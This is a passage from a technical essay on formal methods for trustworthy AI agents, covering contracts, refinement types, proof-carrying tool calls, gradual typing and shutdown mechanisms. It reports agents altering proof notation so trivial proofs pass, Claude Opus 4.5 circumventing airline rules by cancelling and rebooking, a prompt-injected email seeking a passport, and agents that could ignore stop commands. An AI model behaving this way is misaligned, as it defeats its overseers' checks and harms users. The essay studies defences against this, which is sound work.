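*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) treats meeting a contract as a probability, estimated as the share of runs in which every condition holds. If a model meets its contract on 99% of calls, independently each time, it has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 calls. The program therefore has to keep the checks on and needs a safe response when a check fails. Leoveanu-Condrei's system asks the model to correct its answer, but if that doesn't work, it can return the unchecked answer anyway, in which case the contract enforces nothing.

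An agent's behaviour can also change while its code stays the same. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the examples of a provider retiring a model and another team revising a policy. An agent that met a contract last month may therefore violate it today, even if the developer made no mistake.

Design by contract also assumes that an author will make the repair. Eiffel Software attributes a violation to an author who was not careful enough, but nobody wrote a model's behaviour line by line, and its provider may never hear of the failure. There is also little point in penalising the agent. Ye and Tan note that an agent created for one task simply stops, so they assign accountability to how the orchestrator, the agent that delegated the work, divided up the resources. But the orchestrator may also be a model, which raises the same problem, so a person or an organisation must ultimately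 be accountable.

### What blame can still do

Findler and Felleisen's rule assigns blame to whoever supplied the bad value, which for a model call usually means the model. For accountability, it is probably more useful to ask who could have prevented the harm. In all 38 cases that Weng and colleagues triggered, changing the surrounding program stopped the original failure. The program's developers could make that change, but the model could not repair itself. Assigning responsibility this way shouldn't excuse model providers entirely, especially where no ordinary check could have caught the problem.

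Song proposes a way to decide who should respond when an agent fails. If the contract covered the situation and a test existed, engineers repair the program or its sources of information. If the contract covered the situation but no test did, they add one. If the contract was ambiguous or silent, its named owner decides what it should require. Song also forbids any system that improves the agent from changing the agent's scoring criteria. The proposal is sensible, but Song illustrates it with worked examples and offers no controlled experiment.

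Tracking blame over many runs can also help a company decide which model to trust with which job. One violation is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary. Xiao and colleagues' sample of recorded runs contained 14 unsafe runs by GPT-5 and 417 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such comparisons are fairer when broken assumptions are counted separately from broken guarantees, because a model shouldn't look worse when its tools were unreliable.

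A contract can check only conditions that somebody has written down. A contract containing only the airline's written rules would have recorded no violation when Claude Opus 4.5 cancelled and rebooked flights, and so would have assigned no blame.

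## Can what people want be written as a condition checked before each action?

How much a contract can catch depends on how much of what people want can be written as a condition. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as the whole numbers between 0 and 255. A program normally tests a precondition when the call happens, but with refinement types the compiler must prove that the condition will hold before the program runs.

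### How a solver checks a payment

Suppose a family has a travel budget of 2,000 euros and has already spent 900. In an invented language:

```
spent : Number = 900
pay   : {q : Number | q >= 0 and spent + q <= 2000} -> Receipt
```

The vertical bar means "such that", so `pay` accepts only amounts that fit in the budget. Now suppose a program calls `pay(fare)`, and the compiler knows only that `fare` is between 0 and 600. The call is safe if every amount in that range is also an amount that `pay` accepts. In that case, the type of `fare` is a subtype of the type that `pay` requires. To check this, the compiler has to prove an implication, known as a proof obligation:

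for every *q*, if *spent* = 900 and 0 ≤ *q* ≤ 600, then *q* ≥ 0 and *spent* + *q* ≤ 2000.

The compiler passes the obligation to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a counterexample, a *q* that satisfies the "if" part and violates the "then" part. No counterexample exists because the total can't exceed 1,500, so the compiler accepts the call. If `fare` could be as high as 1,200, the solver might return *q* = 1,150, which brings the total to 2,050, and the compiler would reject the call.

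When the fare is known only at run time, the compiler can still insist that the program compare it with the budget:

```
if fare >= 0 and spent + fare <= 2000
then pay(fare)
else askFamily(fare)
```

Inside the `then` branch, the compiler can assume the comparison is true, so the obligation holds. The check still happens at run time, but the type ensures that nobody leaves it out.

### Refinement types on tool calls

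Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes using refinement types for the calls an agent makes. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and its manifest lists the capabilities it needs. The function that carries out tool calls has this type, in simplified notation:

```
dispatch : {call | capability(call) is in the manifest} -> Result
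```

Metere's theorem is that if `dispatch` passes the type checker, no call with an undeclared capability can reach a tool through the harness, whatever the model does. But the model writes its calls during the run, so no compiler can inspect them in advance. Metere's implementation is a JavaScript function that examines each call as it arrives and raises an error if the capability is not on the list. Checking calls against an ordinary list of permitted tools would do the same. The type mainly helps to ensure that the harness has no route around the check, and even that requires inspecting the harness's code separately.

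The condition also covers only the kind of capability, not how the agent uses it, so a skill allowed to contact one website is allowed to contact any. Metere adds an analysis of the skill's scripts and a search for sequences of calls that would change something without a matching entry in the audit log. Metere proposes searching about 100 calls ahead, but the published code tries every sequence, and ten capabilities already give about 214 million sequences of eight calls.

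A solver can also check calls as the model produces them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which the model proposes a call and the solver checks it against the rules. If the call fails, the model tries again until one passes or it runs out of attempts. The solver also checks whether the agent may stop, so a rule can require the agent to finish something first.

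### A proof with every call

A solver has to settle each condition without help, and no algorithm can do this for every condition people might want to write. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids this limit by making the agent supply a proof that the condition holds. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it takes a long search. Necula introduced this division of labour for ordinary programs in 1997.

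In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, so the two sides sign a formal contract with three clauses that must hold at every instant:

- Spending commitments, including fees, are at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

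The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent can act only by sending tool calls to the Airlock, each with a proof in the language of the proof checker Lean. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent learns why. A sample session goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating.
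2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer.
3. It books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros.
4. An email tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries, and the Airlock refuses.
5. It claims its fee before the visa arrives, and the Airlock refuses again. Once the visa and all three nights are in place, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

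The Airlock recognises neither the conflict of interest nor the prompt injection. It refuses those calls because no valid proof exists for them.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. This is necessary because agents in another Lean-based system have altered the notation so that a trivial proof would pass. The statement depends on the clauses *C*, on the view *v*, which is the information the agent can see, and on a model *D* of the tool. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through state *s*′. For every state *s* that matches *v* and satisfies *C*, the agent must prove that:

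- *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and
- *C*(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds.

Suppose the agent has booked the Aurora and now tries to book a room for *q* euros. During the call, the recorded total is either 900 or 900 + *q*. Both must be at most 2,000, so the agent has to prove that *q* ≤ 1,100, just as with the refinement type. The first condition prevents a call from passing just because the tool's model doesn't cover it.

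Hidden information makes the proof harder. If the agent couldn't see how much it had spent, it would have to prove that the booking was safe even if the total was already 2,000, so it couldn't book anything. The world can also change while the agent works on its proof. Each request therefore includes a limit on how many rounds of the Airlock's routine upkeep may pass before the call, and the proof has to cover any changes during those rounds.

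The people who write the contract state what must remain true rather than list the allowed actions. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed limit of 600 euros a night, which also protects the budget but would forbid a stay with one night at 900 euros and two at 500. They prove that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, their obligation allows a call whenever some safe rule would allow it.

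This way of writing conditions could also have helped with the airline rules that Claude Opus 4.5 got around. Cancelling and rebooking doesn't break a rule against changing a booking, but it would break a rule against the customer ending up on a different flight. That rule would also stop a customer who honestly wants to cancel and buy a new ticket, so somebody would still have to work out what the airline wanted.

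### From correct records to a safe trip

The theorems depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can lead to |
| Control | The Airlock's own upkeep starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and preserves them |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe |
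| Fidelity | The records keep describing the world correctly |
| Adequacy | Whenever correct records satisfy the clauses, the world is safe |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock |

The first four assumptions guarantee that the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent sends. This follows by induction because the contract starts in a permitted state and every later operation preserves the clauses. Under the same assumptions, a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays out after a proof that the goal holds, or it terminates for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

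If fidelity and adequacy also hold, the guarantee covers the world as well as the records. Isolation makes the guarantee hold for every agent, even a malicious one, because people can then establish what the tools do without considering which agent will use them.

The budget shows how this works. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider for a virtual card with a limit of 900 euros, it records 900 euros as committed. For every payment, then,

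amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ amount recorded.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total recorded, which is at most 2,000. Adequacy therefore follows from arithmetic here, while fidelity depends on the provider respecting the card's limit. Bookings are harder, because a genuine confirmation shows only what the booking service reported, and the hotel may still not keep the room.

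Even a proof of adequacy only connects the clauses to a formal definition of "safe", which may not be what the family meant. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates and destinations. Every call could pass and the trip would still be useless. They suggest using AI models to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for trips that satisfy the contract but nobody would want. This seems promising because people often find it easier to recognise a bad result than to write a rule against it.

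But they haven't tested the suggestion or measured how often agents find proofs in time. Other risks remain even if the proofs are easy. The company that runs the agent's model sees whatever the agent sends it, unless the parties arrange otherwise. One side may slip a clause in its own favour into a contract that the other doesn't fully understand. A binding contract can also help two parties collude or make a threat credible.

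### When a model decides whether a clause holds

No formula defines a hotel that suits a family, so both sides of the travel contract appoint an expert, a particular model with a particular prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats this rating as the truth, so the agent only has to prove that the recorded rating is at least 7.

Keeping the first verdict matters because a model's answers vary. If the expert had a 10% chance of giving the Belvedere a 7, an agent that could ask twenty times would have about an 88% chance of getting a 7 at least once. The Airlock prevents this for the same hotel and evidence, but an agent could still submit new photos. A hotel could also write its description to impress the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and adversarial cases, and deciding in advance what evidence it sees and when it may reconsider.

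Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give a model's judgement a smaller role. Before the agent starts, a separate model writes a policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Like LLMbda's planning model, it sees no outside data. If the user asks for a summary of a file to go to Alice, the policy might allow the agent to read the file and then send one email, only to Alice. A second model then judges whether the email really summarises the file. The agent may send it only if

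the fixed rules allow it **and** the judge answers yes.

If an attacker fools the judge into always answering yes, the judge blocks nothing, but the fixed rules still apply. The email might contain something false or private, but it could only go to Alice.

This resembles the travel contract, where even a hotel with a fraudulent rating of 10 has to fit the budget. The two papers differ mainly in what they count as protection. The theorem for the travel contract treats the clause as satisfied once the expert has given a 7, whereas Tiffany and colleagues assume in their security tests that every judge fails. The difference could matter a great deal if a contract released money whenever an expert approved the work, because someone could then get paid just by fooling the expert.

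A model can also supply the facts that fixed rules use. *MENTOR* (2026) combines a solver with a labeler that interprets the ordinary-language text tools return. The rules can then use much more information, but a wrong label could allow a bad tool call or block a good one.

### How much the fixed rules can stop

Tiffany and colleagues measured what remains when all the judges fail. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they used a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. The results covered four models:

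| | Attacks stopped: tool list | Attacks stopped: Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on longer tasks | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Agents under Sapien's policies completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted agents. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, they completed between one and five fewer out of 97. Some failures came from conditions that were too literal. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

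Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, such as whether a message or file had the right content. The AgentDojo figure needs some care because 36% of the successful attacks there shared one goal, making the agent output a certain sentence, which no rule about tool calls can prevent. Still, on both benchmarks, better fixed rules would stop only a small part of the remaining attacks.

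Appointing a judge moves the specification problem but doesn't solve it. The family wanted to know whether they would like the hotel, and the contract checks whether a certain model gave it at least a 7. This is still useful, because people can test a narrow question in advance and the agent can't choose who answers it. Sapien also moves part of the problem to the model that writes the policy. If a user asks it to "handle my inbox", the policy has to be broad, and if she asks it to delete a file but names the wrong one, the policy will allow the deletion.

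### Why human contracts leave gaps

Economists and legal scholars have long held that nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

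They argue that AI designers leave gaps for similar reasons. People can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they think of takes effort. Some things they care about are impossible to describe precisely or to verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

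Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws, courts and customs supply terms the parties never wrote. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, expecting a third party with better information to fill it later. The expert in the travel contract fills a gap in this way to a small extent, but it answers only the question the parties set for it, whereas a court can consider a situation neither side foresaw.

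Suppose a hurricane closes the resort after the agent has confirmed the rooms and obtained the visa. If the records still show valid reservations, the agency can prove that the goal holds and collect its fee. The family has no veto, which protects an honest agency from a client who refuses to pay. But it also leaves no chance to object that nobody meant the contract to cover hurricanes. For rare, high-stakes events, it would probably be better to let either side pause the contract and refer the question to a person.

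Sapien can fill some gaps in the policy during a task. If the user asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, the first policy allows the agent only to read the list, and the policy model writes the rest of the policy after the agent has read it. This works because the user left the details to the list, so anyone who can edit the list can also change what the agent may do.

### Does the specification have to describe people?

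Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds systems with machine-checked proofs, questions whether an alignment specification should be about human values. Evolution produced humans, who write programs, and one could define alignment at any of these three levels. A result that looks good at one level may look terrible at another, and Chlipala doesn't see why the human level should automatically have priority.

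He also avoids it for an engineering reason. Human values resemble an old program that nobody designed to be understandable, and a complex specification tends to produce a complex system with a complex proof. If the specification contains *N* separate concerns, the proof may have to cover the interaction of every pair, or roughly *N*² cases. Telling an AI to learn what people want and then do it doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the instruction doesn't specify how the AI may treat people while it is learning.

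Chlipala's alternative comes from systems such as an internet-connected lightbulb, for which one proof covers everything from the application down to the processor. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he explains that only the specifications at the top and bottom of such a system need to be trusted. Those in between, such as the definition of the programming language, are steps in the proof, so a mistake in one either makes the proof fail or has no effect on the final theorem. An AI could similarly build detailed models of people as internal components, while its top-level specification stayed simple and never mentioned them.

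The travel contract gives the family this benefit on a small scale, because they state one limit on the total and can leave the details of card limits to a proof that somebody else has written. But a proof guarantees only that mistakes won't violate the theorem at the top. If that theorem doesn't mention people, the AI's model of them could be wrong in ways that hurt them, and the proof would still be valid. The lightbulb's purpose is easy to state without describing its owner, but nobody has shown that this is true of alignment, and Chlipala accepts that people may not be clever enough to find such a specification. Even if they found one, they would have to judge it by whether they wanted the results.

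### Which intentions fit

How well a condition captures an intention depends on what the intention is about. For the family's trip:

| What the family wants | Condition a machine can check | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| To stay within budget | Commitments are at most 2,000 euros | Whether the trip is worth the money |
| To keep the passport private | Only the consulate receives it | What the consulate does with it |
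| A flight and hotel that fit together | The dates and cities match | Any other mismatch nobody thought of |
| A hotel they will like | The recorded rating is at least 7 | Whether they like it |
| Good sense in an emergency | None | Everything that makes the decision sensible |

Conditions work best for amounts, recipients, dates and other facts that appear in reliable records. Such conditions can catch some of the most serious mistakes an agent can make, so they are worth writing even though they leave out much of what people want.

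Conditions checked before each action also capture limits better than aims. An agent that books nothing satisfies all three clauses of the travel contract for thirty days, after which the family gets its 300 euros back but has no holiday. The agency has a reason to do the work if its fee depends on the goal, but no proof can make its agent look for a good hotel instead of booking the first one rated 7.

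## Can guarantees be added to an agent system one part at a time?

A company that wants to enforce such conditions may already have a working agent, written without types and connected to old software that nobody wants to rewrite. Gradual typing, which lets checked and unchecked code run together, would let the company add types first to the part that handles money and leave the rest for later.

### The unknown type

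Siek and Taha (2006) formalized this idea in *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages*. Their language has an extra type, written `?`, for anything the programmer hasn't described. A type can also be partly unknown. For example, `Text -> ?` describes a function that takes text and returns something unspecified.

An ordinary checker often requires two types to be equal. A gradual checker requires only that they be consistent, which means that their known parts agree. With ~ for "is consistent with", the rules are:

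- *T* ~ *T*
- *T* ~ ? and ? ~ *T*
- (*S*₁ → *S*₂) ~ (*T*₁ → *T*₂) if *S*₁ ~ *T*₁ and *S*₂ ~ *T*₂

So `Text -> ?` is consistent with `? -> Number`, but not with `Number -> ?`.

Consistency isn't transitive. `Number` is consistent with `?`, the unknown type, and `?` is consistent with `Text`, but `Number` is not consistent with `Text`. If consistency were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other, and the checker would accept everything. Siek and Taha encountered a version of this problem when they first tried to treat `?` as a type that contains all the others. A program could then convert `true` to `?` and then to a number, so the checker accepted code that adds one to `true`.

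### A cast at the boundary

Consistent types can still turn out not to match when the program runs. Wherever the checker has relied on consistency, the compiler therefore inserts a cast, a run-time check that a value has the type the next piece of code expects. Suppose the travel company has added types to its payment module but not to its email module:

```
charge  : Number -> Receipt       payment module
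sendTo  : (?, ?) -> ?             email module

amount  : ? = askModel("How much is the invoice for?")
address : ? = askModel("Where should the receipt go?")
receipt = charge(amount)
sendTo(address, receipt)
```

The compiler accepts `charge(amount)` because `?` is consistent with `Number`, and it inserts a cast just before the call. If the model returns 900, the cast passes the number on unchanged. If it returns "about 900 euros", the program stops with a cast error before charging anything. Siek and Taha prove that if a program their checker accepts terminates, it ends in either a value of the expected type or a cast error.

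Later, the team gives `sendTo` the type `(Text, Receipt) -> Done`. Nobody has to edit the payment module, but the casts move:

| Value | Cast while the email module has no types | Cast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `amount`, from the model | `?` to `Number`, can fail | The same |
| `address`, from the model | None | `?` to `Text`, can fail |
| `receipt`, from the payment module | `Receipt` to `?`, never fails | None |

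The new cast fails if the model returns a list of two addresses, which the old email module might have accepted. By then `charge` has already run, so the customer has paid but gets no receipt. A careful team would check both replies before taking any money.

### What the guarantees promise

A team adding types to a program wants to know that the types won't change anything else. *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing* (Siek, Vitousek and colleagues, 2015) makes this requirement precise. Let *e* be a program that passes the type checker, and let *e*′ be the same program with some of its types replaced by `?`.

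- **Static gradual guarantee:** *e*′ also passes the checker.
- **Dynamic gradual guarantee, removing types:** if *e* returns a value, *e*′ returns the same value, and if *e* runs forever, so does *e*′.
- **Dynamic gradual guarantee, adding types:** if *e*′ returns a value, *e* returns the same value or stops with a cast error.

Here, "the same" means identical except for annotations inside the values. A new annotation can make a program stop but can't otherwise change what it does. New and Ahmed (2018) point out in *Graduality From Embedding-Projection Pairs* that without this property, changing a type could turn a program that prints your calendar into one that tweets your home address.

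The proof first shows that *e*′ can match every step that *e* takes, which gives the result for removing types. The result for adding types follows from this. Suppose *e*′ returns a value. Then *e* can't run forever, because *e*′ would run forever too. If *e* returns a value, *e*′ can return the same one, and since *e*′ has only one possible result, the two agree. Otherwise, *e* ends in a cast error.

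Some designs that mix checked and unchecked code lack this guarantee. Siek and colleagues describe a security-oriented type system for JavaScript in which a small program works with no types or with all its types, but fails when the framework has types and the code that uses it does not. A team that adds types one module at a time would encounter this failure.

When a cast fails, a theorem limits which side can be at fault. *Well-typed programs can’t be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2009) combined gradual types with the blame labels of contracts. In *Recent papers*, Wadler summarises the result by saying that blame always falls on the less precisely typed side. In the example, that side is the model's reply, never the payment module.

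However, the theorem takes the annotations as given. If the payment team had required whole numbers and the invoice had been for 899.50 euros, the cast would blame a correct reply for the team's mistake.

### From values to actions

Reviewers usually care more about what an agent does than about what type of value it returns. New, Giovannini and Licata (2023), in *Gradual Typing for Effect Handlers*, extend gradual typing to effects. In the notation of their language, GrEff, the travel planner could have either of these types:

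```
planTrip : Text -[?]> Receipt
planTrip : Text -[readFile, charge]> Receipt
```

The first version of `planTrip` may request any effect, including those declared in unrelated modules. When checked code calls it but permits only `readFile` and `charge`, the compiler adds a run-time monitor. If `planTrip` then tries to send an email, the monitor stops the program with an error instead of passing the request on.

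Modules can also describe a shared operation in different levels of detail. The compiler compares two descriptions only where both are precise and leaves the rest to run-time checks. In the paper's example, one module defines operations for running several threads, another schedules the threads, and a third uses them. Each module can have precise or imprecise effect types, and all eight combinations pass the checker. New and colleagues prove both gradual guarantees for GrEff, so a company could restrict the effects of one module without first knowing what every other module does.

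The guarantees don't extend to every kind of type. A session type describes a conversation between two programs, message by message. *Gradual Session Types* (Igarashi, Thiemann and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a customer sends the name of a video, receives its price, and then either quits or sends a credit card number and receives a link. Each message changes what may come next, so neither program may reuse an old reference to the conversation. A compiler can enforce this rule in checked code, while in unchecked code each reference carries a lock that closes after one use.

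Igarashi and colleagues prove that any cast error is due to the less precisely typed side, but they also find that the gradual guarantee fails for the language programmers write in. Removing types from one end of a working conversation may therefore break it. Rules for agents often concern order too, such as asking before paying, so anyone adding them gradually needs a proof for that particular system.

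### How much a half-checked system catches

*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies gradual typing to software built from AI models. ComfyUI is a program in which people connect ready-made components to generate images and video. It checks that an image output goes to an image input, but not that the models are compatible. For example, a component trained on depth maps, which show how far away things are, will accept an edge drawing and produce a picture of nested boxes.

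The researchers used a language model to classify 10,134 bug reports and discussions from the project. They found 753 such incompatibilities. In 31.5% of them, the program finished normally but produced a wrong or degraded result. In their checker, ComfyTy, a component's schema describes what it accepts and produces. A component without a schema gets `?` at every connection.

The researchers planted and confirmed 500 faults that ComfyUI's own checks accepted, and ComfyTy caught 66.4% of them. It raised no false alarms on 765 working designs. A theorem also guarantees that removing a schema never causes ComfyTy to reject a design it had accepted.

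But ComfyTy lost most of its benefit when only some components had schemas. Ma and colleagues took 169 faulty designs that ComfyTy had caught and removed the schemas for a random half of the component types. About 48% of the components still had schemas, but ComfyTy caught only 17.7% of the faults. They attribute this to 29 of the 123 component types accounting for all the detections. Detecting a mismatch between two components also requires both schemas, and a random half includes both only about a quarter of the time. A company that chooses which modules to check first should do better than random selection, but checking half of them can still catch far fewer than half the faults.

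ComfyTy inserts no casts, so it doesn't catch bad values from unchecked components during a run. Systems that do insert casts run more slowly. *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence* (Romero, Isla and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that reported potentially enormous slowdowns in some mixtures of checked and unchecked code. The paper's own compiler was competitive with the leading one and sometimes faster, and its speed varied less across mixtures. The slowdown probably matters less for agents, which usually wait much longer for a model's reply than for a cast.

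### Extending trust one module at a time

Suppose the company can review one module a month. In the first month, its reviewers study the payment module, agree on its types and turn on the casts. They can then rely on those types even though the email module has not been reviewed. The agent keeps working throughout, and the reviewers can use the record of failed casts to see which unchecked parts most often supply bad values and to help them decide what to review next.

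*Turn* (2026) describes a language for agents that takes a similar approach. The language applies strict types where a model's reply enters the program and leaves ordinary variables unchecked, on the argument that most of the uncertainty is at that boundary. This seems a sensible place to begin, but the language has to enforce the types at run time. TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript, adds no run-time checks, so a type annotation alone wouldn't stop a bad reply from reaching the payment module.

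The mathematics supports only some of the claims that people might make for this plan:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing types from a working program never breaks it | Theorem for Siek and colleagues' core language and for GrEff, false for gradual session types |
| Adding types leaves the result unchanged or stops the program | Theorem for the same two languages |
| A failed cast is the fault of the less precisely typed side | Theorem, if the annotations are right |
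| Reviewers can trust a checked module inside an unchecked agent | Analogy: the theorems cover types, while trust also depends on what the module does with correct values |
| Each new checked module makes the agent safer by a similar amount | Analogy, and ComfyTy's results count against it |

### When the model can see the type

The dynamic guarantee compares two programs that differ only in their annotations. In an agent, an annotation may also become part of the prompt, which may change what the model writes.

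Suppose the invoice is for 900 euros, or 850 if the company pays today. Without a type on `amount`, the model explains both options, the cast before `charge` fails, and an employee looks at the invoice. With the type `Number`, the harness prompts the model for a number. The model writes 900, the cast succeeds, and the company misses the discount. Under the guarantee, adding a type can only make a program stop more often, but here it prevented the stop that would have led an employee to check the invoice.

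Something similar happens in ordinary languages that let code inspect types. Siek and colleagues describe a function that tests whether its input is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. Under some definitions of this test, changing only the input's type annotation changes the answer, which breaks the guarantee. A language model that is given the expected type can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues' formal model allows for this because it represents the language model as a separate arbitrary function for each expected type.

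Types can also change what a model writes, rather than just check it afterwards. In constrained decoding, the harness blocks any token that would break a given format. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) includes a small test of this with a model of about two billion parameters. When the format included the types of the arguments, all 46 of the model's tool calls had complete and correctly typed arguments, compared with 43 of 52 without them.

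Forcing a model's output to fit a type isn't always helpful. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *Imprompt*, present a language in which a program can prompt a model for the day of the week and require the answer to be true or false. An ordinary cast would fail on "Tuesday", but constrained decoding forces the model to write "true" or "false", so the program continues with a meaningless answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that constrained decoding may also skew the model's output. *ChopChop* (2025) found that when a constraint conflicts with what a model has begun to write, the model typically can't recover.

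Retries cause a milder version of the problem. In *Turn*, a reply that fails its check goes back to the model with the error message, up to three times by default. The final answer may be better, but it is a new answer that the model wrote after seeing the error.

A team can recover part of the guarantee by keeping the prompt fixed and adding a cast only after the reply arrives. An ordinary cast to a simple type such as `Number` either passes the value on unchanged or stops the program. The team could run the program on the same saved replies before and after adding types. Any difference other than a cast error would point to a bug in the program or the language. The team needs a separate experiment to find out whether showing the type to the model improves its replies.

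Models also vary from run to run, whereas the proof for adding types relies on the program having only one possible result. In *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*, Toro, Olmedo and Ye (2026) design a gradual language for programs that involve chance. Its types can specify that a login service gives an answer 95% of the time and an error 5%, or leave some of those probabilities unknown. Their dynamic guarantee covers only cases where both versions of a program finish and the more precisely typed one raises no error. When Toro and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, they found that several results in the 2023 version of their work did not hold as stated.

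Applying this to an agent would be difficult. The language's run-time checks compare whole probability distributions, but each call to a model normally gives the harness a single reply, and nobody knows the exact distribution it was drawn from.

### Can a cast check meaning?

A cast to `Number` can't check whether 900 is the right amount. A refinement type could also require the amount to be within budget, but a wrong amount may be within budget too.

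Stricter rules about form have the same limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) restricts models to names that exist in the program or database they are writing for. In its main comparison, the unrestricted models' failures came from invented names, which the restriction rules out. But the paper notes that the restriction guarantees "availability, not intent", because a model can still choose the wrong item from the permitted list.

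Even a proof may cover less than people assume. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines code that models write in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In one kind of program, Dafny assumes that certain expected results are correct and leaves them to run-time checks, much as a gradual language does with casts. The verifier can accept such a program without proving that it does what it is meant to do. The paper therefore recommends measuring whether the verifier accepts a program separately from whether the specification means what the user intended. A company that reports how many of its agent's modules have types should be equally careful about what that number means.

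Types can carry some information about what a value means if trusted code attaches it when the value is created. ComfyTy's types record whether an image is a depth map or an edge drawing, although ComfyUI doesn't track this during a run. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' bibliography agent, only the function that fetched entries from the database could create `Trusted` citations.

A model's reply has no such history. If the harness has also read the total from the invoice, it can compare that total with the model's answer before it pays. But if only the model has read the invoice, the harness has nothing to compare the answer with.

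## Can a language make an agent accept correction and shutdown?

Even if nothing in the program can show that 900 euros is the wrong amount, a person may notice and try to stop the agent. Summer Yue noticed her agent's mistake, but the agent received her commands to stop only as more text. A programming language can make a stop command take effect regardless of how the model interprets it. But corrigibility also concerns how the agent responds to correction.

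Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four criteria. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new agents it creates.

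All four describe a disposition in the agent. Soares and colleagues argue against building an agent that is inclined to resist and then blocking its ways of resisting, because a smarter agent might find a way that the designers missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Language mechanisms are restraints of this kind, because they act on the program around the model and leave the model's aims unchanged.

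### Stopping a program from outside

An effect handler can end a program by dropping its continuation, but only when the program makes a request, which a program stuck in a long calculation doesn't do. Many languages therefore use polling, in which the program regularly checks whether someone has asked it to stop. Polling works only if the program's author wrote the checks, and an agent writing its own code might leave them out.

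*Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell* (Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues, 2001) describes an interrupt that one thread can send to another at any moment. The interrupt arrives as an exception, which lets the usual clean-up code run when a user presses "stop", as O'Reilly's *Cancellation and Timeouts* explains. If the thread were killed outright while it held a lock on shared data, nothing would release the lock, and other threads could wait forever.

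Even an interrupt can cause this problem if it arrives after the thread takes the lock but before its clean-up code is in place. Marlow and colleagues solve this by letting a thread postpone interrupts until a region of code ends. But their design does not cover "rogue threads", because a thread can ignore interrupts by putting all its code in such a region.

Effect types can prevent an agent from calling the function that postpones interrupts. In Haskell, that function has the type `IO`, so a program that must have the type `BibIO ()` can't call it. The developer can still use it inside a trusted operation. The agent's own effect-free calculations don't need protection from interrupts, since abandoning them does no damage.

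*Asynchronous Effects* (Ahman and Pretnar, 2020) builds interrupts into effect handlers. A program sends a signal to request an operation, then keeps running until an interrupt brings the result, and it can react to other interrupts while it waits. According to *Strong Normalisation for Asynchronous Effects* (2026), a program's type in this system lists the signals the program might send and the interrupt handlers it might have installed. Because these lists are upper limits, they don't guarantee that an agent's program has a handler for "stop", so the harness has to supply one.

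### A stop between payment and booking

Suppose the travel assistant runs this code, where `postpone` marks a region that delays interrupts:

```
postpone
  payment = perform Charge(card, 420)
  booking = perform Book(flight, payment)
```

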